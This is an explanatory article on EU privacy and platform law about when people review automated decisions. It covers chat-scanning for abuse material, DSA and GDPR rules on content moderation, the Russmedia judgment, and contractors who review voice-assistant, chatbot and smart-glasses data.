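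The exception returned in July, although more members of Parliament voted to reject the Council's text than to keep it. Rejection at that stage required 361 votes, an absolute majority of members, and the vote on 9 July was 314 for rejection and 276 against, as IBTimes UK's *EU Backs Chat Control Extension, but the Bigger Fight Over Encrypted Messages* explains. Parliament added an exclusion for communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Such encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message. The exclusion exempts services such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

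The Council accepted this on 23 July, with only Hungary voting against. France agreed so that reports could resume, but its statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) criticised the encryption clause as very broad. The new exception lasts until 3 April 2028. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, the way the exception was brought back could lead to a court challenge.

### What the error figures count

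Companies must report how many users complained and with what result, as well as the number of false positives. The reversal rate, the share of decisions that a company withdraws after a complaint, probably understates the errors, because some people are too ashamed or frightened to complain and the company may repeat its mistake when it reviews the same picture. The companies' reports have also been hard to obtain. Correspondence in *Provider "reports on the processing of personal data"* shows that the journalist Andre Meister asked the Commission for the reports covering 2023 and was still waiting after 45 working days. The Commission eventually released reports from Google, LinkedIn, Meta and Yubo.

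The Commission has evaluated the 2021 regulation twice, in 2023 and 2025, and both times lacked basic data. For the first report, member states should have supplied figures on the results of scanning. According to the digital-rights network EDRi (2024), some sent totals of abuse reports without the proportion that came from scanning or led to any action. Figures on identified children were not detailed enough to link the identifications to scanning. The Commission still inferred that voluntary reporting had helped identify "a significant number of victims", which EDRi considers unsupported.

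The 2025 report again called the available data "insufficient" to judge whether the scanning was proportionate, as quoted in Patrick Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report*. This proves nothing either way, though Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, treats it as proof of failure. But the EU is limiting a fundamental right, and after five years those who want to continue should have to show that this is necessary.

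Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and found 99,375 of them, about 48%, not criminally relevant under German law. Critics of scanning often present this share, which is easy to misread, as an error rate.

This figure is not a classifier's error rate, because companies report according to US law and their own terms of use, and the software may correctly find a picture that is lawful in Germany. For example, teenagers who consensually exchange intimate pictures of themselves may commit no offence. NCMEC also receives reports about public posts and stored files, and some reports begin with a user's complaint rather than with software. The figure can also understate the software's errors, because it leaves out every false alarm that a company's reviewer dismissed before reporting.

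Irish figures distinguish false positives more clearly from other referrals that police did not confirm. Of 4,192 NCMEC referrals in 2020, the Irish police confirmed 852 as child abuse material and classed 471, or 11%, as false positives, according to data that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained. About two thirds of the referrals fell into neither group. Even the 11% may include mistakes by human reviewers as well as by software. The distinction matters less to the people reported, since a company has told the police about them in either case.

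### A photo for the doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his small son had a painful swelling in the genital area. A nurse asked the parents to send photographs before a video consultation, and the doctor who saw the photographs prescribed antibiotics. The father's phone had automatically copied the pictures to his Google account. Two days later Google closed the account for "harmful content". Kashmir Hill, who reported the case in the New York Times in August 2022, identified him only as Mark.

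Google's software had flagged the pictures as possible new abuse material, a reviewer had confirmed the finding, and Google had reported Mark. He lost his email, contacts, family photos and phone number. He explained the infection in an appeal, which Google rejected. The police meanwhile obtained a warrant for everything in his account and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator could not reach him because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark then appealed again with the police report, but Google still refused to restore the account. Hill found a father in Texas with a similar experience.

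The reviewer could see the pictures but not why they had been taken, because the nurse had asked for them during a phone call and the diagnosis was in the boy's medical record. Google told Hill that its reviewers had not noticed a rash or redness, and that paediatricians advise them on such cases. But medical advice is of limited use if the reviewer doesn't know that the child is a patient. A close-up taken for a doctor also lacks the surroundings, such as a bathtub or a birthday party, that make a family photo look innocent.

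Searching the rest of the account did not help Google's staff to see this. They found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman and considered that suspicious too. Mark thought it probably showed a private family moment. The police cleared him, but only after obtaining far more of his private data than the original pictures.

The EU exception for scanning messages would not cover Google's scan of a cloud backup. It would apply if a father in the EU sent the same pictures to a clinic through an unencrypted email service. The reviewer's confirmation would satisfy the rule on new images, and the company would be allowed to report him. The regulation does not change national rules on medical secrecy, but the software cannot reliably recognise a message to a doctor.

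He could complain, and a doctor's letter might persuade the company, but the company would then hold a child's medical details as well as the picture. If the police cleared him, they might never tell the company. The 2026 regulation notes that companies may ask the authorities to acknowledge receipt of a report, but it does not require the police to share the outcome. The company must also delete the pictures within 12 months, so it could not properly review a complaint made after that.

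Reporting a user to the police requires less certainty than permanently closing their account. A report can rest on reasonable suspicion, because investigators can then find out more. Permanent closure punishes the user, and a company could instead suspend the account until the investigation ends and let the user download unrelated emails and photos in the meantime. Google treated its reviewer's judgment as sufficient for both decisions, and did not change that judgment when better evidence arrived.

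A case like this would also distort the statistics. The company would not count it in its reversal rate, because the appeal failed, but a German police force would count the report as not criminally relevant.

### Who has to look

Human confirmation keeps a company from sending every false alarm about a new image straight to the police, but it also means that a stranger opens innocent families' pictures. By Microsoft's own figure, reviewers of grooming alerts would read 12 innocent conversations for every 88 they confirm. Even when an alert is correct, another person sees the abused child. Some flagged conversations may be between victims and their counsellors or lawyers, and the regulation's recitals stress the need for confidentiality in such cases.

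Restricting which employees may open such content reduces the intrusion but cannot remove it, because someone still has to look. A company can instead raise the threshold at which its classifier sends a picture to a reviewer. Reviewers then open fewer private pictures, but more abuse goes undetected.

For new images and conversations, a human check is justified despite the loss of privacy, because a police investigation is far more intrusive than one reviewer. The case is less clear for known images, because opening every match would repeatedly expose the same victims, usually to confirm what is already established. But if attackers can produce false matches, as the scientists warn in their letter, reporting matches unseen is also risky. A company could have reviewers check a sample of matches and any that look unusual, such as those from a sudden rise in alerts for one image.

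### The permanent law

The Commission proposed a permanent regulation in May 2022. It would let a court or independent authority order a company to scan its service for abuse images for up to 24 months, or for grooming for up to 12 months. The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion that general access to the content of communications could affect the essence of the right to privacy, and that tools for detecting new material still made too many errors. Parliament decided in 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages from such orders. In October 2025 the Danish presidency of the Council gave up on compulsory scanning and proposed making the exception that allows voluntary scanning permanent.

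The three institutions have still not agreed. A sixth round of talks on 29 September 2026 ended without a deal on private chats, according to Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) reports that in late November the Council was apparently considering how to get around Parliament's negotiators. Negotiators plan to finish on 8 December, but it is very uncertain whether they will.

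The Council and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent. Parliament would end it and allow only compulsory scanning aimed at suspects, with a judge's permission. A leaked proposal from the Irish presidency, dated 1 December, would also drop the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the voluntary rules. The German Bar Association fears that this would allow client-side scanning, in which software on the user's own device checks messages before encrypting them. Critics expect governments to extend such a tool to other content. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection responded to similar fears in its 2023 *EU academic letter response*, saying that opponents had predicted the same abuse of PhotoDNA 15 years earlier and asking where that abuse was.

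Under Parliament's approach, a judge, rather than a reviewer, would make the first human decision. Nobody would open a family's pictures unless a court had found grounds to suspect someone, so Mark's pictures would probably have stayed private. But scanning often produces the first suspicion, and a judge cannot authorise a search for an offender nobody knows about. This is why child-protection groups, in IWF's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026), ask for a law that keeps voluntary detection. The EDPB also warned in 2024, according to Mondaq, that Parliament's definition of reasonable suspicion did not by itself ensure that court orders would stay targeted.

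## Online posts that reveal sensitive facts

The confidentiality rules for private messages do not cover posts that anyone can read, so a platform can scan public posts without the exception that email and messaging companies need. The Digital Services Act of 2022 (the DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, governs most of what happens after a scan. It sets out how online services must handle illegal content and users' challenges to their decisions.

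Suppose a woman writes on a large social network that her former colleague Daniel is HIV-positive, and Daniel wants the post removed. She says that he spoke about his diagnosis at a public event and asked people to share his story. If that is true, the post may be lawful; otherwise, she has published his health data without permission. Neither software nor a moderator can tell which is the case from the text alone.

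### From the first flag to the second decision

| Step | Main rule | Must a person take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the post | Article 7 DSA, Article 6 GDPR | No |
| Daniel reports the post | Article 16 DSA | No, but the platform must tell him if it uses automation |
| The platform removes the post or leaves it up | Article 22 GDPR, if the effect is significant | Yes, unless an exception applies |
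| The platform gives the author its reasons | Article 17 DSA | No, but it must mention automation |
| The author or Daniel complains, and the platform decides again | Article 20(6) DSA | Yes |

Article 8 of the DSA forbids the EU and its member states to impose a general duty to monitor content, but platforms may search for illegal posts voluntarily. Under Article 7, doing so does not by itself remove their protection from liability. The draft of the EDPB's *Guidelines on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) identifies the platform's legitimate interests as the most suitable legal basis for such searches and considers a DPIA likely to be necessary. No one has to review the posts that a search flags. Article 14 of the AI Act does not require human oversight either, because Annex III does not list content moderation.

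If the software misses the post, Daniel can report it. Article 16 requires every hosting service, whatever its size, to accept notices electronically. According to Hunton, the platform should not make him identify himself unless it needs to, for example to assess the notice or prevent misuse. Here it probably needs to know who he is, because it can hardly judge whether Daniel objects without knowing that the notice comes from him. Article 16(6) allows the platform to process the notice and decide on it automatically, provided it tells him.

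If the platform removes the post, Article 17 requires it to send the author a statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground, the ways to challenge it, and whether software found the post or helped decide to remove it. The platform may reveal who reported the post only where strictly necessary, but if the post is about one named man, its author will probably guess who reported it.

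The disclosure about automation may not show how much a person contributed to the decision. If a moderator approves whatever the software recommends, the platform could tell the author that a person took the decision, although it would still count as solely automated under Article 22 GDPR.

Both sides can complain under Article 20 DSA, the author if the platform removed the post and Daniel if it left the post up. Article 20(6) prohibits deciding complaints solely by automated means and requires decisions "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff". The DSA itself first requires human involvement at this step, which happens only if someone complains. Because supervising a decision is less demanding than making it, a platform might let software propose the outcome of each complaint while a qualified employee monitors the process and checks a few. That may be enough for Article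 20(6), but if the outcome seriously affects the complainant, the platform must also meet the stricter test in Article 22 GDPR. Article 20 binds only online platforms, and small companies are mostly exempt.

### When removal is an automated decision

The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* dates from 17 September 2026 and followed a public consultation on the draft.

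According to the draft, some removals could affect the person who posted the content significantly enough to fall under Article 22. The usual criteria apply, such as a lasting impact or exclusion. Deleting the page through which someone earns a living might meet them, while deleting a spam comment would not. Suspensions for misuse are also likely to significantly affect people's rights, according to the draft. Article 23 DSA allows these suspensions only after a warning, for a reasonable period and case by case. The EDPB expected these conditions to prevent automated decisions. Suspended users also keep the right to a copy of their data in a reusable form.

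Under the draft, a removal remains solely automated if no human takes part, if the human's involvement is not meaningful, or if the human "draws strongly" on the software's recommendation. The last condition comes from the SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, in which the lender and the scoring agency were separate companies, whereas a platform's moderators and software belong to the same company. Under the draft, a platform whose moderators nearly always click "approve" needs one of the exceptions.

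The relevant exception, Article 22(2)(b), covers decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The draft treated the DSA's notice procedure as such a law, but added that automated decisions may not rest on special-category data without explicit consent or a substantial public interest. Daniel is unlikely to have consented to software analysing a post about his HIV status. On a strict reading, a platform could automatically remove an advertisement for counterfeit shoes but would have to leave the post about Daniel's diagnosis online until a moderator could review it.

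The final guidelines remove most of this difficulty. According to the EDPB's report on the consultation, they now recognise content moderation as a substantial public interest, and the DSA as a law that provides suitable safeguards under Article 22(2)(b). The change appears to respond to one participant's warning that applying Article 9 to incidental personal data could hinder the removal of harmful content. A platform may now argue that it can remove the post about Daniel before a person reviews it. A person would then have to be involved only if someone complained.

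The Board made this change in the part on notices from users, so its effect on posts that software finds unprompted is less clear. In its draft, the Board told platforms to avoid special-category data for such posts unless they met the conditions of Article 22(4). Article 9 GDPR requires a law that serves a substantial public interest to be proportionate and to contain specific safeguards. The guidelines do not bind courts, and a court might doubt that telling people about automation is enough.

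### What industry and civil society objected to

The Board received 33 responses, 18 of them from companies and business associations and five from non-governmental organisations.

DOT Europe (2025), an association of online companies, argued that most moderation enforces terms that users have accepted and concerns harmless material, so it lacks the serious effects that Article 22 requires. It also objected to the draft's description of error rates as rather high, because the technology will improve. The first argument is sound for most removals, and the draft does not contradict it, since it refers only to "some" decisions. The point about users' terms is weaker, because accepting terms of service is not explicit consent, and losing an account can be just as serious when the platform relies on its terms as when it relies on a statute. Daniel also did not accept any terms on the author's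 behalf.

*Consultation Response by European Digital Rights for the Draft EDPB Guidelines* (2025), from the digital-rights network EDRi, by contrast asked the Board to state that complying with the DSA does not in itself make processing lawful, and that human oversight must be "effective and informed". It argued that such oversight is impossible, and the GDPR is not satisfied, where the people who run a model cannot understand its logic. This argument is strongest for a model that scores a user's whole behaviour. It matters less for the post about Daniel, which a moderator can read without understanding why the software flagged it. She lacks information about the event at which he may have spoken, and a more transparent model would not supply it.

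The Board mostly moved towards industry's position on what platforms may do. The draft had said that detection should involve no personal data "insofar as possible", but in the final version the Board acknowledges that detection often has to involve such data. It also clarified the legal basis for voluntary searches and noted that platforms may need to identify people who report content, to prevent misuse. The Board's list of the main changes does not include a higher threshold for treating removals as Article 22 decisions or a rule on opaque models.

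Despite DOT Europe's opposition, it also kept the position in the final guidelines that a recommender system's choice of what to show a user may itself be an Article 22 decision if it can have serious consequences. In Daniel's case, an algorithm that puts the post at the top of his colleagues' feeds could do more damage than leaving it on a page that hardly anyone visits.

### Whether complaints reach a person

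In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not let people explain their appeals or supply evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Until recently, then, an employee reviewing a complaint from the post's author would have seen little more than the software had.

On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's commitments on reporting illegal content legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Within four months, Meta must add a text box and let users attach up to three files. Reporting illegal content will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20. The author could then attach a recording of Daniel speaking at the event, or Daniel could explain that he never spoke there. But to win, Daniel might have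 to send Meta proof of his identity and private messages about his illness, which another stranger would then read. If either of them took the dispute to an independent settlement body under Article 21 DSA, still more people would see the file. DOT Europe complained that the draft guidelines did not explain how platforms should share data with these bodies.

The commitments do not settle who examines the evidence. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements"), reports signs that Meta automates both moderation and complaint handling. If no qualified employee supervised the complaint decisions, Meta would breach Article 20(6) of the DSA. Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, told Ströbele Romero that the organisation had documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe this year, over 360 of them in the EU, and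 that account holders described their efforts under the DSA as largely unsuccessful. These reports come from people with a grievance, so they cannot show how often Meta decides wrongly. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who reviews the attachments and what part automation plays. The Commission told netzpolitik.org that ending this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content. It has no open proceedings on Meta's moderation or complaint handling.

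The DSA requires platforms to publish data, including indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and the number of decisions they reverse after complaints. Platforms also send their statements of reasons to a public EU database, which records whether they used automation. But platforms classify their own decisions, so two with identical procedures could report very different shares of automated decisions if only one counted a moderator's routine click as a human decision.

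Reversal rates also depend on whether the platform divides by complaints or by removals. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, 20 authors complain and five get their posts back. The platform could report that 25% of complaints succeeded or that it reversed 0.5% of its removals. Neither figure would help readers judge the 980 removals that nobody complained about.

### Russmedia: checking before publication

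These steps all come after the post has appeared or the software has reacted to it, but the CJEU has added an earlier duty for one kind of platform. In 2018 an unknown person placed a false advertisement on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia, in which a woman appeared to be selling sex. It contained her real phone number and photographs of her. After she complained, Russmedia took it down within about an hour, but other websites had already copied it, according to Mondaq's *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR*.

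In December 2025 (C-492/23) the Court held that the marketplace's operator, Russmedia, was a controller of the data in its users' advertisements. Russmedia had not known about the advertisement in dispute, but it set the conditions under which users uploaded, arranged and spread advertisements. The operative part, in *CJEU Case C-492/23* from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), requires the operator to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication and to verify the advertiser's identity. According to the CJEU's press release *Data protection* (2025), the operator must also check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. Otherwise it must refuse the advertisement, unless, as PwC's *ECJ* adds, another GDPR exception applies. The law firm eh.at notes that a false claim about someone's sex life is still sensitive data.

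The operator could not rely on the rule that protects hosts unaware of illegal content. Wünschelbaum explains that this is because the GDPR requires services to build in safeguards for sensitive data from the start, and an exemption that depends on knowing about a specific item cannot replace those safeguards.

Only small sites can check every post by hand. If a marketplace receives 10,000 advertisements a day and a person needs one minute to check each, the work takes about 167 hours a day, which requires 21 full-time employees. At the same rate, a social network with 100 million posts a day would need more than 200,000 employees.

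Now suppose that 100 of the marketplace's 10,000 daily advertisements contain sensitive data, and that software finds 95 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Staff would have to examine 293 advertisements a day, which at two minutes each would take two people about five hours. The five sensitive advertisements that the software missed would appear without human review. If the software refused all 293 by itself, 198 harmless advertisements would never appear.

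In practice the duty therefore seems to require automated screening, although the Court did not prescribe a technology. Software is best at recognising sensitive subjects, but the broad reading of Article 9 makes even this hard, since an advertisement for a used wheelchair may reveal something about the seller's health. Checking who placed an advertisement does not always require a person. The false advertisement contained the woman's real phone number, so a confirmation code sent to that number would have reached her and not the impostor. People are most useful where the answer depends on context, such as when an advertiser claims to have consent or another exception might apply.

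It is uncertain whether the judgment applies beyond online marketplaces. If it applied to Daniel's case, the network would have to hold back the post until the author showed that Daniel had consented or that another exception applied, such as Daniel having made the diagnosis public himself. The final EDPB guidelines contain a new part on the judgment's subject, but its heading mentions only advertisements on online marketplaces. The Court also held that the appropriate measures depend on the circumstances and risks of the processing. But Keller (2026), in *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia’s Reach in European Courts*, thinks that most platforms would be taking a significant risk if they ignored the ruling, because little in it distinguishes their business from Russmedia's. She expects them to filter whatever they can afford to and to broaden their own terms to avoid difficult cases.

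Keller (2026), a former lawyer for Google, writes in *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* that people have asked Google under data-protection law to remove nearly 7 million web pages from its search results. By Google's count, 3.2 million of those requests were legally invalid. Google has an interest in that count, but even if it is too high, a platform that granted every such request would remove a great deal of lawful material.

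She also warns that a person who relies on the GDPR could now credibly argue that the platform should neither tell a post's author about its removal nor let her appeal. If a national court agreed, the woman who wrote about Daniel would lose the only step at which the DSA requires a person to be involved in her case. The judgment does not require that result, because denying the operator an exemption from liability is separate from the author's right to complain. The platform can also tell her that it has removed the post, and hear her objection, without disclosing anything about Daniel that she did not write.

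## Staff who listen to recordings and read chats

Companies that run voice assistants and chatbots pay people to listen to recordings and read conversations. They do this to find mistakes and improve the software, and increasingly to find users who may be about to hurt someone. Unlike people who publish posts, users who ask a voice assistant for a recipe or tell a chatbot about a divorce usually don't expect strangers to hear or read what they say.

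EU law rarely requires staff to listen to recordings or read chats. Most chatbots and voice assistants are not high-risk systems, so Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply to them. Where it does apply, as with a chatbot that ranks messages to a crisis service, the provider must enable the people who use the system to oversee it, but does not have to let its own staff read the messages. A company that reviews private conversations therefore has to justify doing so under data-protection law, not the AI Act.

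### Voice assistants in 2019

In 2019 a contractor who reviewed Dutch recordings for Google gave more than 1,000 of them to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, according to the National Law Review. Reviewers transcribed short clips so that Google could compare what people had said with what its assistant had understood. VRT's journalists heard conversations in bedrooms and between parents and children. In 153 clips nobody had given the command that activates the assistant. Google had removed the account names, but the journalists were able to find some speakers who had mentioned their address.

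On 1 August 2019 the data protection authority in Hamburg announced proceedings to prohibit Google, for three months, from letting employees or contractors evaluate recordings. The GDPR normally leaves cross-border cases to the authority where a company has its main EU office, which for Google is Ireland. Hamburg planned to use Article 66, which lets another authority take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months. Lomas (2019), in *German data protection authority orders Google to halt human review*, called this an order. According to Inquirer Technology's *Google halts Assistant speech data transcription in EU* (2019), however, Google promised not to transcribe recordings in the EU for at least three months once the authority had opened proceedings. Hamburg therefore did not have to decide whether the listening had been lawful.

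Drozdiak and Turner (2019) reported in *Apple, Google, and Amazon May Have Violated Your Privacy* that Apple also suspended its review programme and that Amazon let users opt out. Apple later resumed the reviews with its own employees, using only recordings from users who had agreed.

Later that August, Hamburg said that it was investigating Facebook too, according to *Germany Is Investigating Facebook for Transcribing Users’ Audio Messages* (White and Drozdiak, 2019). Facebook had used people to check automatic transcription in its Messenger app, and the investigation covered conversations between humans as well as commands to machines. Checking conversations is more intrusive, because the other person may never have used the transcription feature. Now that the ePrivacy Directive covers messaging apps, a company would normally need the consent of everyone in the conversation.

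### Chatbot conversations

Companies read chats mainly to improve the product and to prevent harm. Google tells users in its *Chat AI Privacy Hub* that reviewers may read and annotate their conversations to improve its products, and that it disconnects the conversations from the user's account first. In its notice for Gemini, its main chatbot, Google (2025) explained that it stores reviewed conversations separately and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. This policy was still in place in May 2026, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas. Disconnecting a chat from the account therefore also prevents the user from deleting it. A reviewer may still be able to identify a user who typed their own name or described a rare illness.

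In August 2025 OpenAI disclosed that a small team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others, and may refer imminent threats to the police, as Al-Sibai reported on the news site Futurism. A few weeks later OpenAI announced that it was developing features to keep chats private "even from OpenAI employees", with planned exceptions for the most critical risks, including threats to someone's life and massive cyberattacks.

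OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company reviews chats. Classifiers, lists of blocked terms and other tools flag an account or conversation. A trained reviewer with limited access then reads the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation, and considers the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules or pass it on for closer investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. If staff see signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may also alert the parent, sharing only the information needed to keep the teenager safe.

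OpenAI says it reads so widely because a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a longer pattern. That is plausible, but the post contains no figures on how many conversations staff open or how many turn out to be innocent, so outsiders cannot tell whether the procedure exposes a few hundred users or a few hundred thousand.

Human review poses a greater privacy risk when a chatbot can read a user's email, because the reviewer may see messages from people who have never used the chatbot. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's regulator announced that several companies had given up plans to train AI models on private messages that their agents can access (Data Protection Commission, *DPC statement on AI agents*, 2026). The regulator considers such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR. The commitments concern training, so a company could still argue that it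 may open the same messages for a safety investigation.

### Footage from smart glasses

On 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that contractors in Nairobi were viewing private footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses* (2026). The contractors, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, labelled images to train Meta's AI. They described footage of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. One worker thought the wearers were unaware of it, because "if they knew they wouldn't be recording", quoted in Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026).

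Meta acknowledged that it sometimes uses contractors to review content that people share with its AI, and said it first filters the content, for example by blurring faces, according to tportal's *Meta na meti regulatora zbog pametnih naočala* ("Meta targeted by regulator over smart glasses"). The descriptions of intimate scenes come from workers. The reporters interviewed more than 30 Sama employees and former Meta employees, and some workers said that faces were sometimes visible despite the blurring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta glasses captured and shared intimate images without users’ consent, lawsuit claims* (2026). In June the G7 DPAs (2026), the data protection authorities of seven large economies, noted a growing number of such reports without endorsing them.

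Meta says it does not use the photos people take for their own gallery. But when a wearer asks the AI what a sign means, the glasses take a picture that Meta may keep for training and that never appears in the gallery, according to Engadget's *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*. Wearers may therefore not know the picture exists. More than 70 people have joined a lawsuit in California, and some allege that the glasses also recorded without being asked. Meta disputes the claims.

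People nearby know even less. According to Biometric Update's *Meta's smart glasses privacy defense falters*, the warning light on newer models stays off when the AI uses the camera. Bystanders therefore get no warning of pictures that a contractor might later see. Many people don't understand the light even when it does come on. In a study by the German organisation HateAid, 61% of adults did not recognise it as a recording signal, Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*.

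The UK regulator called the workers' claims "concerning" and said it would ask Meta for information, according to a BBC report on MyJoyOnline. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted in October, says that a company that analyses pictures to answer a wearer's question can be a controller, even if the wearer is exempt from the GDPR because the use is purely personal. The company cannot leave it to wearers to inform the people they film. In November the Dutch authority advised consumers not to buy such glasses for general use for now. Dutch campaigners have asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales and to stop Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands, and expect a ruling by 24 December. These steps concern filming and training more than the contractors, and none settles whether Sama's staff could lawfully see the footage.

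Since September, Meta has let wearers opt out. If they do, it uses a picture only to answer the wearer's question and shows it to nobody. The option does not cover voice recordings, and people in the picture cannot opt out.

### What the GDPR requires before anyone looks

Suppose a visitor to a hospital asks her smart glasses to read the label on a box of medicine, and the picture they take also shows a patient in the next bed. The company wants a contractor to check whether the AI read the label correctly.

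The company first needs a legal basis under Article 6, and will probably rely on its legitimate interests. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2026), final since 10 November, set three conditions. The interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for it, and the person's own interests must not outweigh it. Processing isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work just as well. The company could instead pay volunteers to photograph medicine boxes, much as some AI companies pay people to film themselves cooking or doing laundry. It might reply that volunteers take better pictures than a visitor in a dim ward, but it would have to show that the difference matters.

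The third condition depends partly on what people can reasonably expect. According to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board (EDPB) Releases Smart Glasses Statement* (2026), the Board thinks companies will find it particularly hard to justify using footage for AI training, because bystanders would not expect it. Consent obtained after the recording is not valid. Soares reports that the Council wants the GDPR to name legitimate interests explicitly as a basis for AI training, and would drop the unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed.

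The picture also shows that the patient is in hospital, which is health data, so the company needs an exception under Article 9, and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. The visitor can give explicit consent for herself but not for the patient, and the exception for health care does not cover a contractor who is checking software. A chatbot company that reads messages about suicidal thoughts has a similar problem. The exception for vital interests applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and someone typing to a chatbot may be capable. Without explicit consent, the company would need a specific law that allows it to read the messages. This is so even if the company never sought health data, because the Court of Justice held in the Meta case that a company's intention does not matter.

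Data minimisation means that the contractor should see the box but not the bed or the patient in it. The company must also tell people about the review in advance. Ireland's regulator has told companies that no amount of information given afterwards makes up for failing to inform people beforehand, according to ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. In its UK terms, Meta tells users that it may review their interactions with its AI and that this review may be "automated or manual (human)". When the BBC asked about the contractors, Meta sent a link to its terms without identifying the relevant section. Users who found that sentence would still not learn that the reviewer may be a contractor in another country, and the patient would not be informed at all.

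An outside review company is normally a processor. Under Article 28, its contract must limit it to the controller's documented instructions, bind its staff to confidentiality, allow audits, and require it to delete or return the data when the service ends. Article 32 requires both companies to keep the data secure. According to Sama, its staff work in controlled rooms without phones, after background checks and privacy training. Such measures make leaks less likely but do not reduce what each worker sees. They also help keep human review secret. The public learned about it in 2019 and 2026 because reviewers talked to journalists. An authority can find out the same things by demanding the contracts and the DPIA, without anyone risking their job.

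If the reviewer is outside the EU, the rules on international transfers also apply, even if the data stays on a server in Ireland and the reviewer only views it remotely. Unless the European Commission has recognised the country's data protection as adequate, the company usually has to sign standard contractual clauses and check whether local law would undermine them.

When a hospital processes health data for care, the duty of professional secrecy also covers outside reviewers, and an ordinary confidentiality clause in a contractor's employment contract may not satisfy it. A hospital that sends dictated notes to an outside transcriber should therefore check whether national law extends medical secrecy to that person.

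### Ways to check with less exposure

A company can reduce what its reviewers see in several ways, and most of them also remove something that a reviewer may need.

| Method | What the reviewer does not see | When it defeats the check |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Everything outside the sample | The problem is rare |
| Redaction | Faces, names or other chosen details | The judgment depends on those details |
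| Pseudonymised queue | Whose account it is | The person needs help, or their history matters |
| Staged access | The rest of the file, until there is a reason to open it | The first excerpt looks harmless |
| Access logs | Nothing | Nobody examines the logs |
| On-device checks | Whatever stays on the device | The software on the device is wrong |
| Automated triage | Whatever the software does not flag | The software misses a case |

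Random sampling works well for measuring quality but poorly for finding rare threats. If an assistant mishears about 5% of commands, a company needs about 1,800 recordings (1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01²) to estimate that rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, whether the assistant receives a million commands a day or a billion. Estimating the rate for each of 20 dialects with the same precision would take about 36,000. A company that listens to far more than this needs another reason for the review to be necessary under the GDPR. If one chat in 100,000 contains a credible threat, a random sample of 1,800 chats has less than a 2% chance of including one.

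Automated triage suits rare cases better. Suppose 10 million chats include 100 credible threats, and software finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless chats. Staff then read about 10,100 chats instead of 10 million, although more than 99% of the chats they read are harmless. The ten missed threats are among nearly 10 million unread chats, so staff would have to read about a million at random to find one. The company can estimate how many threats the software misses by testing it with invented ones. This is much less intrusive, but it tests only the kinds of threat that somebody has thought of.

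Redaction software also makes mistakes. If it blurs 99% of faces in 100,000 pictures that each show one face, 1,000 faces remain recognisable. Blurring the face does not make a picture of someone on the toilet less intimate. Hiding names and places can also make a threat impossible to judge. A reviewer who reads that the user will be waiting for "[name]" outside "[place]" cannot tell whether the target is a neighbour or a character in a novel.

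In a pseudonymised queue, a code replaces the account name. This hardly hinders staff who are correcting transcripts. When staff review conversations to protect someone, one employee can judge the conversation without knowing whose it is, and another, who has not read it, can look up the account if the first asks for police or medical help. Pseudonymisation protects users less if they identify themselves in what they say, as some speakers in VRT's recordings did.

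Under staged access, a reviewer first sees an excerpt and gets more only for a stated reason. OpenAI limits its in-depth investigations to a small subset of cases, but the first reviewer already sees the surrounding conversation. A stricter version would start with the flagged message and a few lines around it. This would expose less but miss the cases that OpenAI worries about, in which no single message looks alarming, and a chat that the first reviewer dismisses may never get a second look.

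On-device checks would have been most useful against accidental recordings. The speaker or the glasses could confirm that somebody gave the command before sending anything to the company. The company would then not receive most of these clips, but it would learn about the device's mistakes only when users reported them.

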